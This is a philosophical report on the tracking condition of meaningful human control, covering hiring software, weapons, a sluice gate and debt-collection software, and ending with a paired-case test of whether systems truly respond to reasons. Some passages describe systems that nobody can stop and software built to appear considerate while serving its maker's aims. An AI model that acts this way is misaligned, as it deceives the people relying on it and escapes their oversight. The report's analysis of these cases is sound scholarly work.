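The algorithm treats a reason's distance as if it were its importance. A society's interest in saving fuel is more distal than Lucy's plan to drive home and conflicts with it, but hardly anyone would want her car not to start for that reason. John ought to stop because somebody may be dying, not because the duty is distal.

The scale is a useful checklist for identifying relevant reasons. With it, engineers who had considered only whether the brakes and steering obey the driver would notice that they had forgotten her plans and the law. But they couldn't use it to decide which reasons to leave out. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio themselves say that the choice of which reasons a system should track "remains a normative question" on which reasonable people may disagree.

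The scale also helps somewhat with whose reasons count, because it shows who typically has which kind of reason. But it gives only a list of candidates, not a way to decide among them. It is unclear where the cyclist belongs on the scale, because her wish for more space is as immediate as the driver's intention to steer, but she is not trying to control the car.

The scale ranks reasons but sets no threshold for how reliably a system must respond to any of them, so it does not determine how much responsiveness is enough.

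It also leaves open what counts as part of the system. One objection to the algorithm is that a machine would need to understand reasons to recognise conflicts between them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reply that the people in the system can supply this understanding, or that designers can build suitable responses into the technology. They may be right, but an engineer still has to decide how much human help to count, as she did with the driver in the simulator.

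### Whether interpretations have converged

After reviewing work on weapons, cars and healthcare, Calvert found "an apparent divergence rather than convergence" in how people apply meaningful human control. He thinks the proximity scale is still too abstract for practical use. His own framework has nine principles and a general map of the people and organisations that influence a machine. He finds tracking harder than tracing to fit into this framework, because someone has to define and validate the reasons for each system.

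Calvert nevertheless regards the concept's breadth as a strength, since narrower concepts leave out some of the ways people control machines. That is a good argument for using a broad concept to survey those ways, but a test has to rule some cases out. He also writes that tracking requires a system to act in accordance with what is "explicitly and implicitly humanly acceptable", which is even vaguer than the original wording.

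Other recent work interprets tracking in several ways. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) takes it to mean that a system recognises and carries out people's moral intentions. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) replaces moral reasons with the methodological standards that a community of scientists accepts, and treats control as a continuum. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), a paper about authorship and generative AI, argues that we can determine what control is meaningful only in concrete contexts. Some of this variety is harmless because scientists and artists care about different things.

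The differences within research on driving are harder to explain away. In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) returned to the problem of overtaking a cyclist, this time with AI models that interpret both images and text. Adding a list of human reasons to a model's instructions moved its decisions closer to what experts recommended, but the model responded unevenly to different features of the situation. *CARE-Drive* uses expert judgement as its standard, whereas the 2025 study used weighted scores, although four researchers worked on both. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* combines measurements of drivers' behaviour with questionnaires about their experience of control. A car could do well by one of these standards and badly by another, and the tracking condition does not determine which standard to use.

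There is more agreement on the distinction between proximal and distal reasons. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Its example is an agent that answers messages and arranges meetings for the head of a research group. The agent has a good reason each time it declines a meeting, such as a full diary. But over a week it turns away mostly students who want supervision, although mentoring them is one of her most important commitments. A test that scored each decision separately, like the one for the invented car, could give this agent full marks.

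Baum and colleagues observe that the theory of meaningful human control still leaves open which reasons of which people a system should track. They propose that, before the agent starts work, the person in charge write a "normative agenda" setting out what the agent is for, what it may do, which considerations matter and when it must ask a human. Much of the content comes from her roles, since a supervisor has duties to her students and a member of an institution must follow its confidentiality rules. She then inspects what the agent has done and revises the agenda.

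This makes clear whose reasons count, and she cannot tailor a list to results she has not yet seen. But Baum and colleagues accept that reasonable people in comparable positions could write different agendas in good faith. One group leader might give students priority over journalists while another did the opposite, and each might have an agent that followed her agenda perfectly. An inspector could check each agent against its own agenda, but would need another standard to judge whether either agenda had left out a relevant reason.

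## When human reasons do not settle what to do

Suppose the head of a research group has written an agenda that includes every relevant consideration, and her agent weighs them all correctly. Two students ask for the last free hour of her week. One has a thesis due soon, and the other is thinking of leaving the university. There may be good reasons to see either student, and no further fact that makes one choice right. Kozlovski argues that such cases are common and that the theory of meaningful human control has no account of what a system should do in them.

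He calls this reasons underdetermination. Reasons underdetermine a choice between two options if they establish neither that one is better nor that the two are equally good. The problem would remain even if everyone agreed on a precise list of relevant reasons.

### How reasons can run out

Kozlovski assumes that a rational choice depends on how the reasons for and against each option compare. If one option is better, a rational person chooses it, and if two are equally good, she can pick at random. But Joseph Raz thought that many choices fit neither description. In his example, someone must choose irrevocably between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better for him, yet it would be odd to say that they are exactly equal in value. Raz held that most of the time, people have several options that reason permits and none that it requires.

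Philosophers disagree about why this happens. Raz thought that our values are incomplete, so nothing determines exactly how much each consideration contributes. Others, such as John Broome, think the cause is vagueness. Whether law is the better career may be a borderline case, just as whether one man is balder than another may be. Chang argues instead in *Human in the Loop!* that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable and in the same neighbourhood of value overall, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

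People often blame hard choices on incommensurability, which strictly means that two things have no common unit of measurement. Justice has no unit, for example, but Kozlovski points out that we can still say that rejecting immigrants because of their names is less just than using fair quotas, so the lack of a unit does not by itself make a choice hard. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses "incommensurable" more broadly, for any two options that are not equal even though neither is better.

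### The small-improvement test

To distinguish these cases from a tie, one can improve one of the options slightly. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, compares a job as an accountant, which offers more financial security, with a job as a musician, which offers more artistic pleasure. The argument is:

1. The accounting job is neither better nor worse than the music job.
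2. The accounting job with an extra $500 a year is better than the original accounting job.
3. The better-paid accounting job is still not better than the music job.
4. If the two original jobs were equally good, anything better than one of them would be better than the other.
5. Therefore, the two original jobs are not equally good.

A sceptic may question step 3. Perhaps the better-paid job is slightly better than the music job, and the person choosing cannot tell. In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) gives Chang's reply, which uses a case where the person seems to know everything relevant. She tastes apple pie and lemon sorbet and finds neither tastier. She likes the pie more with whipped cream, but still not more than the sorbet. This case isn't decisive, because people may be unable to detect very small differences in their own enjoyment. Wang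 notes that only a minority of philosophers think hard choices have an answer that is merely hard to know. If that minority is right, a perfect machine could find the answer that people miss, and Kozlovski's objection fails.

Step 2 is also open to doubt. In *Computing Apples and Oranges?*, Sahlgren and Laitinen discuss Hsieh's suggestion that some values come in clumps, like marks for essays. Two essays can equally deserve the top mark even if one is slightly better written. If careers are like this, an extra $500 may not make the accounting job better in the relevant sense, and the two jobs could be tied after all.

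### Abigail and April

Kozlovski uses a hiring example with two candidates to discuss responsibility, not underdetermination. Herbert, a human resources executive, hires Abigail and rejects April, who complains of ethnic discrimination. In another version, from a 2022 paper by Baum, Mantel, Schmidt and others, Herbert rejects April because accredited software recommends it. The software is biased against Black women, but he justifiably believes it is not. This software plainly fails to track reasons, because April's race and sex are no reason to reject her.

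A variant of the example illustrates underdetermination. Suppose the software has no such bias. Abigail has more experience, April submitted a better sample of her work, and neither is the better candidate overall. Out of 10, the software gives Abigail 9 for experience and 6 for her sample, and gives April 6 for experience and 9 for her sample. It then adds up the scores using weights that sum to 1. The last column shows April's total if she had slightly more experience, raising her experience score from 6 to 6.2.

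| Weight on experience | Abigail | April | April with more experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 7.35 | 7.65 | 7.74 |
| 0.50 | 7.50 | 7.50 | 7.60 |
| 0.55 | 7.65 | 7.35 | 7.46 |

The software recommends April if the weight is 0.45 and Abigail if it is 0.55. If both weights are reasonable, nothing about the candidates explains why one of them gets the job. The recommendation depends on a number that an engineer chose, perhaps because it worked well in tests. Equal weights don't solve the problem, because they make the candidates tie exactly, and April's small improvement then breaks the tie in her favour. If the candidates were on a par, that improvement should not have decided who gets the job.

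Software can also respond to something that is obviously irrelevant. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that placed the résumé that matched a job at different positions in a list of 15. A small language model without special training was severely biased by the résumé's position, and a model trained on such lists remained highly sensitive to it, although a different design reduced the problem. The researchers could detect this bias because they knew which résumé matched the job. If Abigail and April are on a par, neither recommendation is a mistake, so the order of their files could decide who gets the job without anyone noticing.

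### Why a perfect machine would not help

Better engineering can stop the order of the files from affecting the choice, but it can't create a reason to prefer Abigail. On Kozlovski's reading of the tracking condition, a system must identify the relevant reasons, weigh them and act on the result, without relying on a random or arbitrary process. If the weighing favours no single action, even a machine that makes no mistakes must either choose on some other basis or not choose at all.

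Kozlovski argues that existing proposals for tracking do not solve this problem. Veluwenkamp's proposal to track only normative reasons doesn't help, because normative reasons are often the ones that fail to settle the choice. A moral operational design domain excludes some reasons from consideration, but those that remain may not settle it either. Kozlovski reads the proximity scale as requiring a numerical value for each reason, and thus a unit of measurement that may not exist. He imagines soldiers who mutiny over unpaid wages and poor conditions. Their commander could negotiate, punish them harshly or do something in between. Kozlovski considers it absurd to have software assign numbers to justice, deterrence and reconciliation and calculate the best response.

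This is somewhat unfair, because the scale only ranks reasons by distance and doesn't need to measure their strength. But a rule that uses this ranking can still select one action when the reasons support several. The rule also doesn't help choose between Abigail and April, since experience and a good sample of work are about equally distant from the decision to hire someone.

A defender of the tracking condition can reply that people's reasons also leave choices open. Someone who becomes a clarinettist when she could just as reasonably have become a lawyer still responds to reasons, and nobody would deny that she has guidance control. It is unclear why a machine should have to meet a higher standard. The best answer is probably that *she* settles what her reasons leave open, for example by deciding what kind of life she wants, whereas a weight that nobody thought about may settle it for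 the software.

Kozlovski concludes that the tracing condition requires people to have more than access to a system's reasons. He imagines a meal planner that chooses a banana over a pear because the banana is creamy. Creaminess is a reason to choose the banana, but the explanation doesn't show why it mattered more than the pear's sweetness. Such an explanation may be enough to show that the system did not rely on a bad reason, which is what matters most for blame. But a doctor who gives an organ to one patient and not another should be able to justify the choice between them. She can't do this if she knows only what counted in favour of the first patient. The choice also does not express her own values if she had no access to the value judgements behind it.

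### Handing the choice to a person

In his 2025 paper, Kozlovski suggests three responses but does not defend any of them as a solution. A system could flag hard choices for a human, designers could build in a method for resolving them, or the theory could rely less on reasons. He thinks the third might work for tracing in some systems, but probably not for tracking.

Chang supports involving a human, and Kozlovski argued in his 2023 essay that people who delegate hard choices to AI give up the power to shape their own identity. Although a person and a machine have the same reasons to consider, Chang thinks the person can do better because people can create new reasons by committing themselves to an option. If Herbert commits his company to valuing original work above experience, he creates a human reason to hire April, and the software can track that reason. Someone who thinks the problem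 is vagueness would say that Herbert has only made a vague standard more precise, but the software would still be following a human decision.

However, the software must first recognise that the choice is hard, and Wang argues that a system designed to optimise cannot do this. If it gives each option a total score, one score must be higher or the two must be equal. Some systems instead list the "Pareto optimal" options, those for which any alternative that is better in one respect is worse in another. But this list can include easy choices, such as one between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. A machine evenly split between two options may just be uncertain, or the options may be equally good. Language models can describe a choice as hard, but Wang thinks they are playing the role of a decision-maker, not making the choice.

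Wang suggests combining several scoring models with slightly different weights, and treating a choice as hard if the models rank the options differently. In the table, the models with weights of 0.45 and 0.55 rank Abigail and April differently, and they still do after April's small improvement, as they should. Wang has not tested this in practice. Somebody would also have to decide which weights are reasonable, because a very wide range would make almost every choice count as hard.

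Even a machine that recognised hard choices could not always wait for a person to make them. Wang points out that a car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous and would defeat the purpose of automation. People can sometimes avoid this problem by choosing a rule in advance. Wang describes a study by Bertsimas and colleagues that simulated hundreds of rules for distributing donated livers in the United States. Sharing livers over longer distances gave sicker patients more access but increased transport times. The researchers eliminated any rule that was worse than another in some respect and better in none, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. Software can then apply the chosen rule to every liver.

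It may still be unclear who should choose the rule. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) argues that hard choices are political when they involve people with different interests and unequal power. Herbert may have the authority to commit his company to a hiring policy, but the policy also affects applicants.

### Picking at random

A machine could also choose at random among the options that reasons leave open. Chang thinks that, as far as the options themselves are concerned, tossing a coin is always permissible if they are incomparable or the relevant concept is vague, but never if they are on a par. If she is right, whether a machine may toss a coin depends on an unresolved dispute about why reasons run out. Wang is more lenient and thinks a coin toss is fine for choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. It often seems wrong for weightier choices, such as that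 of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to decide whether to fight the Nazis or stay with his elderly mother.

Wang also argues that randomisation partly releases an agent from accountability, because it breaks the causal connection between the agent's internal states and the choice. This matters less if a human is supposed to be responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of the woman who knowingly relies on a coin toss suggests that Herbert could also be responsible for a random choice. If he decides that the software should draw lots between candidates who are on a par, he can explain and defend that decision to April. He can't give her a reason why Abigail deserved the job more, because there was none.

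### Requiring less of tracking

The remaining answer, which Kozlovski does not give, is to weaken the tracking condition so that a system only has to avoid the options that reasons exclude and may choose any of the others. This fits Raz's view that reasons often make several options acceptable. It may not be much of a change, since the official condition requires a system to be responsive to reasons and does not mention a single best action. For example, a weapon that holds its fire when children are present has responded to the decisive reason, even if nothing settles which way it should turn next.

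But this version is too weak for hiring. Suppose the software rejects Black women whenever they are on a par with another candidate. It never recommends anyone whom the reasons exclude, yet it discriminates against Black women over hundreds of vacancies. Defenders could add that a system must not choose on grounds that there is good reason to ignore, such as race. This would rule out the discriminatory software but perhaps not an arbitrary weight of 0.55, which seems harmless if it affects only one vacancy. But if a thousand employers used the same software, April could lose to Abigail every time, even though April was never the worse candidate. If each employer drew lots separately, April would have a fair chance at each job.

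## Whether a system can track reasons while no human controls it

Critics can object that a system might meet the tracking condition perfectly with no human in control, because the condition is about how the system responds to reasons. Suppose the hiring software never rejects anyone for a bad reason and draws lots fairly when candidates are on a par. It could do this even if nobody at the thousand companies understood it or had any say in what it does.

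### A human style of control

In a 2023 analysis of the many possible meanings of "meaningful human control", Scott Robbins notes that "human" can describe either who is in control or the style of the control. Chess commentators use the word in the second sense when they dismiss a move as not "human". They call a brilliant, unexpected move an "engine move" because a computer would play it. In this sense, a machine could itself exercise human control if it made decisions the way a person would.

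Robbins reads the tracking condition as requiring a system to make decisions in line with human moral reasons, which it could do without a human taking part in any aspect of a particular decision. He links the condition to machine ethics, a field whose researchers try to give machines the ability to reason about morality. He is inclined to think that human-like control by a machine is neither desirable nor possible.

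The phrase "human moral reasons" allows his reading, since it could mean the kind of reasons that humans recognise. But it could also mean the reasons of particular humans. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to intend this second meaning, because their summary mentions the reasons of the people who design and deploy the system. They would also accept that a particular decision need not involve a human, since they do not think an operator must start each attack.

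Robbins himself describes a case where the absence of humans seems harmless, in which a simple program decides on loans by applying clear rules that people chose. No human takes part in individual decisions, but people have settled what makes a good applicant. If the program instead learns its own rules from past loans, and nobody can evaluate those rules, people have lost control over something that matters. The worry is therefore about systems that humans do not control at any level, however well the systems behave.

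Robbins also gives the example of an algorithm that draws up a shopping list from someone's past purchases. The shopper does not know which considerations the list is based on, and Robbins compares this to letting one's child decide what to buy. A child who knows the household well might buy exactly the right things, and the parent would be happy with the shopping without having controlled it.

### Alignment and control

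In AI research, the alignment problem is the problem of making a system's goals and behaviour fit human values. Kozlovski writes that tracking can be understood as a form of this problem. He means this as an explanation, not a criticism. But if he is right, a critic can say that what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call control is actually alignment.

A perfectly benevolent dictator would respond to every good reason his subjects could give him, and would change his policies if their needs changed. His subjects would be lucky to have a ruler who tracked their reasons so well, but they would not control him.

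Norbert Wiener, a pioneer of automatic control theory, already distinguished alignment from control in 1960. He warned that if we use a machine whose operation we cannot effectively interfere with, we had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one we really want. Alignment matters so much in his warning because control is missing. Likewise, when Elon Musk presented his plans for a humanoid robot in 2021, he said that it would be friendly, but also that people would be able to overpower it and run away from it. Friendliness is a kind of alignment, and being able to overpower or escape the robot would be useful if that alignment failed.

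Control can also exist without alignment. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy imagines a self-driving car that directly obeys every spoken order. When a passenger on a motorway tells it to stop, it stops abruptly in traffic and causes a crash. The car did exactly what the passenger said, although the passenger presumably did not want a crash.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm treats alignment, which is whether a thing tracks a person's values, wishes or instructions, as one aspect of control among several. The others are how well she understands it, whether she can monitor it, whether she can intervene, and whether she can change or stop it. A person can have more or less of each aspect, and the aspects can be spread over several people. The dictator's subjects have alignment, and they might also understand him well and monitor him by reading about his decisions every day, but they cannot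 intervene, or change or stop him.

If Nyholm is right, tracking is part of control but not all of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can agree, because they call tracking necessary for control and never claim that it is sufficient.

They could also argue that tracking requires more than alignment. Kozlovski quotes a later paper by Santoni de Sio and colleagues in which tracking concerns the relationship between "human controllers and controlled intelligent systems". A machine that served humanity's values in general, without responding to its controllers, would then fail to track. But this reply depends on already knowing who the controllers are. If a controller is just someone whose reasons the system tracks, the dictator's subjects are his controllers. Otherwise, the theory needs an account of what else makes someone a controller.

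### Four cases

The four cases below help show how serious the problem is. The commander who carries out an unlawful attack comes from the 2018 paper, and the other three cases are invented.

A hospital buys a second-hand delivery robot to carry laundry. Its previous owner, a cold store, had programmed it to avoid anything warm so that its frozen cargo would not thaw. Patients are warm, so the robot reliably gives way to them. Nobody at the hospital knows why. The robot's behaviour matches what the staff have reason to want, but only by accident.

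Fifty years ago, an engineer built an automatic sluice gate to protect a town. Whenever the river rises above a certain mark, the gate opens and the water floods an empty meadow. The engineer has since died, and nobody can alter the gate or shut it down. The gate still does what the townspeople would want.

Suppose a commander knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict, and uses it anyway to gain a military advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that the attack meets both the tracing and tracking conditions. The weapon does not respond to many relevant features of its surroundings, but it does respond to the ones she wants it to.

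A lender sincerely wants to spare people in hardship, and buys debt-collection software that the manufacturer has promised will do so. The software asks debtors about illness and unemployment and writes a sympathetic note on each case, but it pursues whoever is most likely to pay, regardless of their answers. The manufacturer designed it this way because he gets a share of what is collected. Since people in hardship can seldom pay much, the software usually does leave them alone, and the lender is satisfied.

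The robot and the software both seem to be examples of fictive tracking, which is behaviour that looks responsive to human reasons but is not explained by them. The robot gives way, but not because the staff care about patients, and the software spares the poor, but not because the lender wants to be kind. The difference is that somebody built the software to give this impression, and its notes read as if a considerate clerk had written them. Battaglia warns that human and machine autonomy resemble each other only superficially, and the manufacturer is relying on a resemblance of that sort.

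### Whether every tool tracks somebody's reasons

A system that only seems to track one person's reasons may be tracking another's. The hospital robot does what the owner of the cold store wanted, and the debt software does what its manufacturer wants. Since the tracking condition can be met by the reasons of any relevant human, it is unclear whether any designed object could track no one's reasons.

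People design things for reasons, and would have designed them differently if their reasons had been different. If a carpenter had wanted a chair to hold two people, he would have made it wider. If this is enough for covariation, the chair tracks the carpenter's reasons and the condition excludes almost nothing.

A chair should not count as tracking its carpenter's reasons just because he would have built a wider one if his reasons had been different. Fischer and Ravizza's test holds the mechanism fixed, but a wider chair would be a different chair, and the existing one would not change if the carpenter changed his mind.

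This answer excludes chairs but not mousetraps, which stay open until a mouse comes and then snap shut, as their owners want. Defenders of the theory can accept that a mousetrap passes, since people obviously control mousetraps. But a mousetrap would respond to mice in the same way if its owner had died, and the sluice gate likewise keeps responding when no one controls it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recognise that control requires more than responding to *someone's* reasons. They compare a system that fails the tracing condition to a manipulated or indoctrinated person, whose behaviour responds to someone's reasons but not to his own. So they rely on tracing to deal with at least some of these cases.

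### Luck, tracing and distance in time

Defenders also reply that accidental matches do not count as tracking, because the tracking condition is about what a system would do in other circumstances. If the hospital robot had stopped only because its battery died just as a patient stepped in front of it, it would not have been tracking anything, because with a full battery it would have hit her.

But the robot that avoids warm things is not lucky in this way. It would also give way at night, in another corridor, or to a patient in a wheelchair, so the subjunctive conditionals about patients are true of it. Imagining a change in what people want shows that its behaviour matches their reasons only by accident. If the staff decided that the robot should go up to patients and offer them clean towels, it would still keep away from them. It therefore fails if it must track the reasons people have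 in mind. If it must track normative reasons, as Veluwenkamp argues, it may pass as long as it only carries laundry and there is no good reason for it to approach anyone.

The debt software is easier to exclude, at least with respect to the lender's reasons. A man who is seriously ill but has savings is in hardship and can still pay, so the software would pursue him against the lender's wishes. The software's successes are not luck either, but they depend on using ability to pay as a proxy for hardship, which fails in cases like his.

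The robot fails the tracing condition because no single person has both kinds of understanding that the condition requires. The hospital staff do not understand what the robot responds to. The owner of the cold store does, but he does not know that anyone might hold him responsible for patients' safety.

The sluice gate is a harder case. The tracing condition requires at least one suitable person "in the design history or use context", and the engineer was such a person. Nothing in this wording requires her to be alive. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that tracing requires there always to be people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent unwanted outcomes, and that it is more than a way of finding someone to blame. The gate fails this stricter version because nobody can do anything about it. The stricter version is better, but it makes human control depend mostly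 on tracing.

The debt software passes the tracing test because its manufacturer understands it very well and knows that people could blame him, so it meets both conditions for meaningful human control. This is true in a sense, since he controls it. But telling the lender only that her software is under meaningful human control would badly mislead her.

Another reply, familiar from the dispute about weapons, is that a person can control a system by acting well before it operates. This is surely right, since someone who sets an alarm clock controls when it rings even though she is asleep at the time.

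However, this reply does not fit well with the subjunctive conditionals. If a commander cannot contact her weapon for an hour after launching it, the weapon will not respond to any change in her reasons during that hour. Either she loses control the moment she launches it, or the reasons that matter are those she had when she could still decide. The second option seems more sensible for weapons and alarm clocks. But the engineer also had her reasons when she could still decide, so this option seems to imply that she still controls the sluice gate after her death.

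### Extending the will and offloading it

Wood (2026) gives the most detailed defence of control at a distance. He discusses weapons that nobody can guide or call back after launch. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood thinks humans need to be in the policy loop but not the firing loop.

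His main example is an anti-tank weapon that detects targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Someone who knows this can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or send it out at night, when enemy tanks are still out but farmers are not. They can also have it switch itself off after an hour, or require several sensors to agree before it attacks. Each restriction reduces what the weapon might do, and together they make its behavior follow closely from what that person wants.

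Wood calls a machine that people use in this way a *will-extending* system. If a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of the map and the weapon does so, each hit results from his will. Wood still considers the weapon under control if it hits a bulldozer despite the soldier's precautions. He compares this to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which the enemy is firing. That soldier controls his grenade even though he cannot be certain that there are no civilians inside.

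Robbins doubts that tracking is enough for control, and Wood denies that it is necessary. In Wood's example, he sets his office thermostat to 72°F, and it heats or cools the room as he intended. A colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting and may fall ill if the room is too cold. This is a moral reason to raise the temperature, but the thermostat does not respond to it.

Wood then makes the thermostat more autonomous. It now uses sensors and machine learning to keep the room at what feels like 72°F to him. On the day of the meeting he is wearing a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room. He supposes that he could have changed the setting only early that morning, and that he forgot about his colleague. In his view, the thermostat is still under meaningful human control, and he is the one who has failed morally.

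Wood is right about who is to blame, but the example counts against the tracking condition only if the system is the thermostat alone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven usually include the operator in the system. Wood and the thermostat together could have responded to the colleague's illness, because Wood could have remembered it in the morning and changed the setting. Like most people who are responsible for a mistake, he was able to respond to the reason but did not.

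Wood also claims that a person who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful human control over the gun, though not over exactly where the bullets land. The shooter is to blame if he hits someone. But this example is hard to reconcile with the rest of Wood's account, which requires people to be competent and able to foresee reasonably well what their weapons will do. Without that requirement, a commander could gain control of any weapon just by launching it recklessly.

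Wood contrasts will-extending systems with *will-offloading* ones, mainly using the example of software that recommends targets to soldiers. The soldier sees the recommendation before he has thought about the target himself, and it influences how he thinks about it afterwards. If he comes to trust the software more than his own judgement, he will approve whatever it recommends. Wood concludes that the soldier then has no meaningful control, although he presses the button each time. Such software may still look safer than a weapon that nobody can recall, because a human makes every final decision. Wood adds that not all such software undermines control in this way, and that much depends on its design and on soldiers' training.

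Herbert is in a similar position when he rejects April on the software's recommendation. Kozlovski says that Herbert in effect becomes a messenger for the software and is not responsible for the discrimination in any of three senses: it would be unfair to blame him, he can't explain why April was rejected, and the decision does not show that he holds discriminatory values.

Kozlovski's software is biased, but will-offloading is most relevant to the tracking condition when the software is excellent. Suppose it responds to every relevant reason, and Herbert approves all its recommendations without thinking. The software tracks reasons and a human is in the loop, but Herbert doesn't control whom his company hires. The people who built the software may have control if they understand it and can change it, but otherwise perhaps nobody does.

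Wood's distinction also helps with the four cases, because it raises the question of *whose* will a system extends. The debt software extends the will of the manufacturer, and the lender has offloaded her decisions to it without realising. The robot still extends the will of the man with the cold store, who has forgotten about it. The weapon used in the unlawful attack extends the commander's will. Wood sets such cases aside by assuming that everyone acts in good faith, but the idea of extending a will doesn't require the will to be good.

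But the distinction does not replace tracking. To tell whether a machine extends someone's will, we need to know whether its behaviour depends in the right way on what she wants. That dependence is roughly what the tracking condition was supposed to explain.

### Three repairs

There are at least three ways to strengthen the tracking condition so that it excludes systems that nobody controls. These changes and the assessments of them below are original to this report.

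- **Present reasons:** the system must respond to the reasons people have now, so that it would act differently if they changed their minds.
- **Explanation:** those people's reasons must explain why the system behaves as it does.
- **Power to change:** at least one person must be able to change what the system does or stop it.

| Case | Who is in control | Original condition | Present reasons | Explanation | Power to change |
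|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital robot | Nobody controls how it treats patients | Pass, if reasons are facts | Fail | Fail | Pass, if staff can switch it off |
| Sluice gate | Nobody any longer | Pass | Fail | Pass, through the engineer | Fail |
| Unlawful weapon | The commander | Pass | Pass until launch | Pass | Pass until launch |
| Debt software | The manufacturer | Pass for him, fail for the lender | Pass for him, fail for the lender | Pass for him, fail for the lender | Pass for him; the lender can only stop using it |

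Requiring that the reasons explain the system's behavior excludes fictive tracking by definition. This requirement yields the right result for the robot and the lender, but it does not exclude the sluice gate, because the engineer's reasons do explain why the gate opens.

This repair would also cause problems for machines that keep learning after deployment. The longer such a machine learns by itself, the less its behaviour may reflect anything its makers had in mind. Wood excludes these machines from his argument for a related reason, since he assumes that humans have ultimate control over the programs their weapons run.

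Requiring that humans have the power to change a system excludes the gate, but this requirement is too weak by itself. The hospital staff can switch off the robot, but it is still an accident that the robot is kind to patients. They are like the operator who can intervene but has no way of knowing when she should. Requiring that somebody be able to stop every action would be too strong. Wood points out that defences against incoming missiles often have to work without a human in or on the loop. A ship's crew can still decide when to turn such a defence on and off, which should be enough.

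Responsiveness to present reasons looks like the best single repair, but it gives acceptable verdicts in all four rows if we accept that the commander's control ends at launch. Few people would accept this, because she chose the target and the weapon, the attack is over within the hour, and it would be absurd if she could escape responsibility by throwing away her radio.

The three repairs work better together, with two additions. One is to say who controls a system, not just whether a human does. The manufacturer controls the debt software and the lender doesn't, so an answer that doesn't say who has control will mislead one of them. This addition also resolves the puzzle of the unlawful weapon. The commander controls it, which is why she is culpable, but the legislators who outlawed such attacks do not.

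The other addition limits how long a past decision can count. The commander's decision covered one attack, in circumstances she could largely foresee, and the weapon stopped when the attack was over. The engineer, however, was deciding about floods in general, and the gate has no end date. If families move onto the meadow, the gate will flood their homes for reasons that were good fifty years ago. Wood similarly says that responsible use of autonomous weapons will require narrow limits on where and for how long they operate.

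No general rule fixes how long a system may run without human control. An hour may be too long for a weapon in a crowded city, while a year may be fine for a gate above an empty meadow. The circumstances must still be those that somebody considered when she decided to let the system run. A condition strengthened in this way would still allow systems to make particular decisions without a human, as Robbins observed. But the town would need somebody who visits the meadow from time to time, decides whether the gate should stay in use, and can close it.

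## How real tracking could be told from its appearance

The lender's debt software selected debtors by their ability to pay. To discover this, she would have had to ask what it would do with someone who was seriously ill but had savings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to human reasons, so somebody must be able to answer such questions.

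Much of the recent evidence comes from language models, programs such as ChatGPT that respond to text with text. Researchers can describe a situation to a model, change one word, ask again, and repeat this thousands of times, which is much harder with a self-driving car or an autonomous weapon.

### Good answers and good grounds

In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and other researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it produces morally appropriate answers, but it is competent only if it bases them on morally relevant considerations. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the danger they call the facsimile problem, in which a model imitates the form of moral reasoning without stable underlying commitments.

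This distinction is close to the one between tracking and its appearance. The philosopher Joshua May, one of Haas's co-authors, told the UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site, that "AI should be sensitive to morally relevant reasons". He doesn't count a model as competent if it predicts the right answer without responding to those reasons. But moral competence doesn't involve any particular person, so evidence of it supports the claim that a machine tracks normative reasons and does little to show whether it follows its users' reasons.

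The usual tests cannot separate competence from performance. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed the literature and found that researchers mostly check whether a model matches human judgements on carefully prepared scenarios. A model could match those judgements without tracking the reasons for them, just as the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them would have done well on photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow.

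Haas and her co-authors recommend varying both morally relevant and irrelevant details of each question. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should change its answer when the party is added to the question, but not when the day is.

### The paired-case test

One can turn this idea into a test of tracking with four steps:

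1. Present a case and record the response.
2. Present the same case again, to see how much the response varies by itself.
3. Change one fact that should alter the response, and check that the response changes in the right direction.
4. Change one fact that should make no difference, and check that the response stays the same.

Suppose a lender writes 200 files about healthy debtors with jobs and savings, all of whom she would want to pursue. In one copy of each file, she makes the debtor seriously ill but leaves his income and savings unchanged. She considers the illness a reason to spare him. In another copy, she changes only his street. She runs three programs on the files and counts how often each one switches from pursuing the debtor to sparing him.

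| Invented program | Same file again | Debtor becomes seriously ill | Debtor's street changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability-to-pay program | 0 of 200 | 6 of 200 (3%) | 0 of 200 |
| Erratic program | 20 of 200 (10%) | 180 of 200 (90%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| Careful program | 2 of 200 (1%) | 190 of 200 (95%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |

The lender needs to change both the debtors' health and their streets to see that only the careful program responds to illness and to little else. If she changed only their health, the erratic program would look nearly as good as the careful one. The ability-to-pay program would look best of all if she changed only their streets, because it never switches.

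The careful program might still be responding to the word "ill". She could test this by writing that the debtor's *neighbour* is seriously ill, which is no reason to spare the debtor. Some of the irrelevant changes should closely resemble the relevant one, since a program that relies on a proxy is most likely to fail on those.

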